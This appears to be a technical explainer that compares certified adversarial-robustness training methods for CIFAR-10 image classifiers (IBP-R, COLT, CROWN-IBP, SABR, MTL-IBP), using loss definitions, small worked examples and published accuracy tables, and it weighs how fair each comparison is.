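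De Palma and colleagues made this a fair comparison by rewriting COLT in Jax, the software they used for IBP-R. Their version ran 5.7 times faster than the original code at this radius, so IBP-R was only about three times faster than COLT, instead of almost 19 times. They also verified the COLT networks with the new verifier. If they had used COLT's published verified accuracy of 60.50%, IBP-R would have been almost 1.5 points ahead. The rewritten COLT had almost the same standard accuracy as the original, and De Palma and colleagues attribute its higher verified accuracy to their verifier.

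The tuning may still favour IBP-R slightly, because De Palma and colleagues tuned it on the evaluation set but ran COLT with the settings its authors had provided. The 2023 paper on expressive losses also tuned on evaluation sets for its main comparison, calling this "seemingly standard practice". But the two methods differ by nine images here, so even a small tuning advantage could decide which one comes out ahead.

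IBP-R's lead in empirical robust accuracy, 0.73 points, is well outside the variation between runs, but it did not lead to more proofs. The gap between its empirical robust accuracy (66.39%) and its verified robust accuracy (61.97%) consists of images for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. In the branching test, a similar share timed out, 22 of the first 500 images (4.4%). A stronger verifier or a stronger attack could narrow the gap. COLT's gap was slightly smaller, at 3.78 points.

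At radius 8/255, COLT's verified accuracy was 0.86 percentage points higher than that of IBP-R without masking, a difference larger than the variation between runs. IBP-R took 57% of COLT's training time.

De Palma and colleagues concluded that masking helped at this radius. With masking, standard accuracy was 1.31 points higher and empirical robust accuracy was 0.89 points higher, but verified accuracy was 0.32 points lower. That is a mixed result for a method intended to make robustness provable. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of masking, because the masked networks were trained with different settings. At 2/255, where the settings were the same, masking made no clear difference.

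The verifier also left more images undecided on the masked networks. The gap between empirical robust and verified accuracy was 5.23 points, compared with 4.02 without masking and 2.95 for COLT. At this radius, COLT's training was slower but produced networks that were easier to verify. In the branching test with UPB, the verifier took 237 seconds per image on the masked IBP-R network and 100 on the COLT network.

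IBP-R improved greatly on the 2018 method of Xiao and colleagues. At 2/255, they reported 61.12% standard, 49.92% empirical robust and 45.93% verified accuracy. At 8/255, their empirical robust accuracy was 26.78% and their verified accuracy was 20.27%, also well below IBP-R's. They used a smaller network, an older verifier and a limit of two minutes per image, so part of the difference in verified accuracy could come from the evaluation.

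But the verifier cannot account for the whole improvement. Even with a perfect verifier, Xiao and colleagues' result at 2/255 could not have exceeded their network's empirical robust accuracy of 49.92%, which is still 12 points below IBP-R's verified accuracy. Network size probably doesn't explain the rest either, since a larger network they trained at this radius had an empirical robust accuracy of only 50.61%. Most of the improvement at 2/255 therefore seems to come from training, although the experiments don't separate the effects of the enlarged attacks, the area penalty and the longer schedule.

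## How does IBP-R compare with IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR?

At a radius of 2/255, IBP-R has much higher standard and verified accuracy than IBP training, and it nearly matches SABR, a method from later in 2022. At 8/255, its verified accuracy is well below that of both. All these methods compute interval bounds during training but use them in different places.

### Where the bounds enter the loss

IBP training bounds the logits over the whole perturbation region and puts the worst case straight into the loss. These bounds are very loose at the start, and training on them alone often diverges, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Their own method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden neurons and then works backwards from the output with CROWN's straight lines. Its loss is

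κ ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ) ℓ(−[(1 − β) m_IBP + β m_CROWN], t).

Here m_IBP and m_CROWN contain lower bounds on the margins between the correct logit and each other logit, and β sets their relative weights. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the second loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Ordinary CROWN requires a backward computation for every hidden neuron, while CROWN-IBP requires only one per class, which on CIFAR-10 takes about as much computation as ten forward passes.

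The CROWN bound is not always the tighter of the two. CROWN sets the slope of a ReLU's lower line to 1 if u is greater than |l|, and to 0 otherwise. In the small network from the earlier sections,

y = 0.25 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1],

the slope is 0 and the bound is −0.75, the same as IBP's. If x could go up to 1.1, the slope would switch to 1. CROWN's bound would then drop to −1.75, while IBP's would be −0.85. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 8/255, the verified error (100% minus verified accuracy) was 73.34% with IBP bounds and 82.68% with CROWN.

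They also suspect that training on linear relaxations restricts the weights too much at large radii, so in most of their experiments they lower β from 1 to 0 during training. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP ends up as IBP training, and the CROWN bounds mainly stabilise the early phase. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, β stays at 1 throughout.

SABR, which stands for small adversarial bounding regions, applies IBP to only a small part of the perturbation region. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, compute its loss for each image as follows:

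1. Run a PGD attack and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Choose a box radius τ below ε. If a box of that radius around the point would stick out of the perturbation region, move the point inward until it fits. Call the result x′.
3. Compute IBP bounds over the box and train on ℓ(−m_IBP(x′, τ), t).

SABR becomes IBP training when τ = ε, because the box then fills the region, and adversarial training when τ = 0. For values in between, there may be worse points outside the box, so the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bounds are much tighter. In the small network, IBP over a box of radius 0.1 around x′ = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.15 on the margin, compared with −0.75 over the whole region.

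IBP-R uses interval bounds only in the area penalty, which trains individual ReLUs to stop switching between active and inactive. SABR uses its bounds to train the network to keep the correct logit above the others throughout the box.

SABR also depends on a strong verifier. As Müller and colleagues shrank the box, the share of images they could verify with IBP fell quickly. The share they could verify with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, rose at first and fell only when the box became very small.

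### Published accuracies

These are the results on CIFAR-10 that later papers usually quote, with standard accuracy first and verified accuracy second, in per cent.

| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 or 54.50 / 30.50 |
| IBP-R | 78.19 / 61.97 | 51.43 / 27.87 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 |

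CROWN-IBP has two entries at 8/255 because they come from different training runs. De Palma and colleagues took 54.50/30.50 from the original CROWN-IBP paper. That run kept half of the loss on clean images until the end of training, which favours standard accuracy. The original paper's main result at this radius, 33.06% verified accuracy, came from another setting. Müller and colleagues instead quoted 46.29/33.38 from a later implementation by Xu and colleagues. In both entries, CROWN-IBP verifies more images than IBP-R at 8/255.

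The other methods in the table had the advantage of larger networks. The IBP and CROWN-IBP results come from seven-layer networks with 17.2 million parameters, and SABR used the same kind of network, while IBP-R's networks had 2.1 million. At 2/255, IBP-R came within about one point of SABR on both measures with roughly an eighth of the parameters. De Palma and colleagues conjectured that IBP-R would become more competitive at 8/255 with networks of comparable size.

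### The methods on the same networks

Mao and colleagues later compared the methods on networks of similar size. The table shows their results at 2/255 as percentages. CNN7 is the standard seven-layer network in this field.

| Network | Method | Standard | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | IBP | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Small | SABR | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Small | IBP-R | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| CNN7 | IBP | 67.93 | 55.85 |
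| CNN7 | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 |
| CNN7 | IBP-R | 78.43 | 60.87 |
| CNN7, double width | IBP | 68.06 | 56.18 |
| CNN7, double width | SABR | 79.89 | 63.28 |
| CNN7, double width | IBP-R | 80.46 | 62.03 |

IBP-R clearly leads on the small network, but the comparison is not quite fair. Its figures come from the 2022 paper, whose verifier had 1,800 seconds per image, while Mao and colleagues gave their verifier, MN-BaB, 200 seconds for SABR. More time for SABR might narrow the gap in verified accuracy, though not the 2.6-point gap in standard accuracy.

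SABR and IBP-R also may not have used the same small network. Mao and colleagues describe theirs as the four-layer network that COLT and IBP-R used, but the IBP-R result at 2/255 came from a five-layer network with 49,402 hidden ReLUs. The four-layer network in the IBP-R paper was for 8/255 and had 16,634. Mao and colleagues may have counted layers differently. If not, they trained SABR at 2/255 on a network with a third as many ReLUs, which would exaggerate IBP-R's lead.

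The CNN7 results are more reliable because Mao and colleagues used the same verifier and 1,000-second limit for all three methods. At normal width, SABR has higher standard and verified accuracy than IBP-R. At double width, IBP-R's standard accuracy is 0.57 points higher, but its verified accuracy is 1.25 points lower.

On the larger CNN7 network, IBP-R's verified accuracy was about one point lower than the 2022 result on the small network, though the training set-up and the verifier had also changed. Doubling the width raised IBP-R's standard accuracy by 2.03 points and its verified accuracy by 1.16, compared with 0.65 and 0.44 for SABR.

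### Why IBP-R falls behind at 8/255

Tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact, helps explain the difference between the two radii. Measuring it requires the smallest box that contains the network's outputs, which is too hard to compute for a ReLU network over a full perturbation region. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness in a vanishingly small region around each image, where no ReLU switches on or off and the network is linear. On small networks where they could also measure tightness exactly, this approximation was off by at most a few per cent.

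Their results for the small network were:

| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Verified accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At 2/255, IBP's output box is about 30 times too wide on the IBP-R network, compared with 1,000 times on the PGD network. Verifying the IBP-R network therefore still relies on branch-and-bound.

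At 8/255, each pixel can move four times as far as at 2/255, so more ReLUs can switch and bounds can loosen further. IBP bounds have become almost exact on SABR's network at this radius, but they are still about eight times too wide on IBP-R's, so branch-and-bound has much more to do there.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. On the small network at 8/255, IBP-R's verified accuracy is 3.3 points below SABR's. The 2022 verifier left about 4% of images undecided, so more thorough verification could account for the whole difference. It can't account for all of the larger gap to SABR's published 35.13%, because IBP-R's verified accuracy could not have exceeded its empirical robust accuracy of 31.89%. The rest must come from differences between the networks, and size is an obvious candidate.

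In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network at many radii. At radii up to 0.005, the high tightness from IBP-based training reduced verified accuracy. At radii of 0.01 and above, it increased verified accuracy, because the benefit of easier proofs outweighed the loss in standard accuracy. Of the two usual radii, 2/255 (about 0.008) is near the crossover and 8/255 (about 0.031) is well above it.

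IBP-R's penalty doesn't directly aim for tightness. Consider a network with

y = 2.25 + ReLU(2x + 3) − ReLU(x + 2), with x in [−1, 1].

Both ReLUs are always on, so y is x + 3.25 and lies between 2.25 and 4.25. IBP gives 0.25 to 6.25, so the tightness is one third. But no interval in the hidden layer or at the output contains zero, so the area penalty is zero and does nothing to tighten the IBP bounds. A verifier that uses linear relaxations doesn't need tighter IBP bounds here, because its relaxation is already exact.

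### Expressive losses

In their 2023 paper on expressive losses, De Palma and colleagues suggest that the best methods have something in common: one parameter can move the loss all the way from adversarial training to IBP training. They call a family of losses L_α *expressive* if it meets these conditions:

- L_0 is the adversarial loss, computed at the point the attack found.
- L_1 is the verified loss, computed from bounds over the whole region.
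- For every α from 0 to 1, L_α lies between these two losses.
- L_α is continuous in α and increases with it.

(This α is a mixing weight, not IBP-R's enlargement factor.) SABR meets the definition with α = τ/ε. De Palma and colleagues also constructed simpler examples. CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss,

ℓ(−[(1 − α) m_adv + α m_IBP], t),

where m_adv contains the margins at the attacked point. MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and then mixes them:

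(1 − α) ℓ_adv + α ℓ_IBP.

A third version, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the losses.

IBP-R is not expressive, because no penalty coefficient ρ can turn its loss into the IBP loss. The always-on network above proves this. If y is the margin between two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−y)). The worst point is x = −1, where y = 2.25 and the loss is 0.10. IBP's lower bound on y is 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.58. Because the area penalty is zero, IBP-R's loss without the ℓ1 term is 0.10 for every ρ. In networks that do have ambiguous ReLUs, a large enough ρ raises IBP-R's loss above the IBP loss, which the definition of expressivity also rules out.

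This matters most at 8/255, where De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs with α around 0.5 for all three of their new losses. A substantial part of the training signal therefore came from IBP bounds on the logits, and IBP-R has no equivalent setting. At 2/255, the best α values for MTL-IBP were between 0.001 and 0.01, which is close to pure adversarial training, so a light penalty may have a similar effect there.

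The published results don't clearly show that an expressive loss was necessary at radius 2/255. Exp-IBP reached 80.61% standard and 61.65% verified accuracy, very close to the double-width IBP-R network's 80.46% and 62.03%. CC-IBP reached 80.09% and 63.78%, and MTL-IBP reached 80.11% and 63.24%. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 53.35% standard and 35.44% verified accuracy. Its verified accuracy is far above IBP-R's, but MTL-IBP used CNN7 and IBP-R used a small network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of network size.

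The new losses drop the area penalty, but De Palma and colleagues kept most of IBP-R's verification set-up. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that MTL-IBP can also use attacks over an enlarged region. The enlarged region has a somewhat different purpose there than in IBP-R, where it is meant to provide spare margin. Kaulen and colleagues compare its effect in MTL-IBP to that of a technique in SABR that shrinks the IBP bounds before each ReLU, which gives the adversarial part of the loss more influence.

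### Newer comparisons

Most of the figures above come from one hand-picked configuration per method, so small differences are hard to interpret. CTBENCH, the 2025 benchmark, tuned its methods more systematically but did not test IBP-R. Kaulen and colleagues criticise CTBENCH for still representing each method by a single trade-off between standard and verified accuracy, often one that favoured verified accuracy and markedly lowered standard accuracy.

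The comparison uses each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations whose standard accuracy cannot be raised without lowering verified accuracy, or vice versa. An automated search tunes everything from the learning rate to the attack radius. It uses a fast verification method to assess candidates because running full branch-and-bound on each one would take too long. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the search found configurations of SABR and MTL-IBP that beat the previously published ones in both standard and verified accuracy. SABR was generally stronger where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where verified accuracy was high. Recent progress also turned out to be smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii.

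Their review of state-of-the-art methods omits IBP-R, and they describe method-specific settings only for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. This puts IBP-R at a disadvantage in any comparison with the newest figures. If careful tuning improved SABR and MTL-IBP, it might improve IBP-R too.

De Palma and colleagues' conjecture about larger networks at 8/255 also appears untested. Mao and colleagues trained IBP-R on CNN7 at 2/255 only. The 2023 comparison by De Palma and colleagues lists each method's best result on any architecture, but its IBP-R result at 8/255 still comes from the small network from 2022.

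In Mao and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, moving from the small network to CNN7 raised verified accuracy from 31.2% to 34.12% for SABR and from 31.0% to 34.17% for IBP. As a rough guess, a similar gain would bring IBP-R to about 31%, still about three points below both. This guess may be too low, because IBP-R gained more than SABR from extra width at 2/255, but IBP-R would need to improve about twice as much as the others to catch up.
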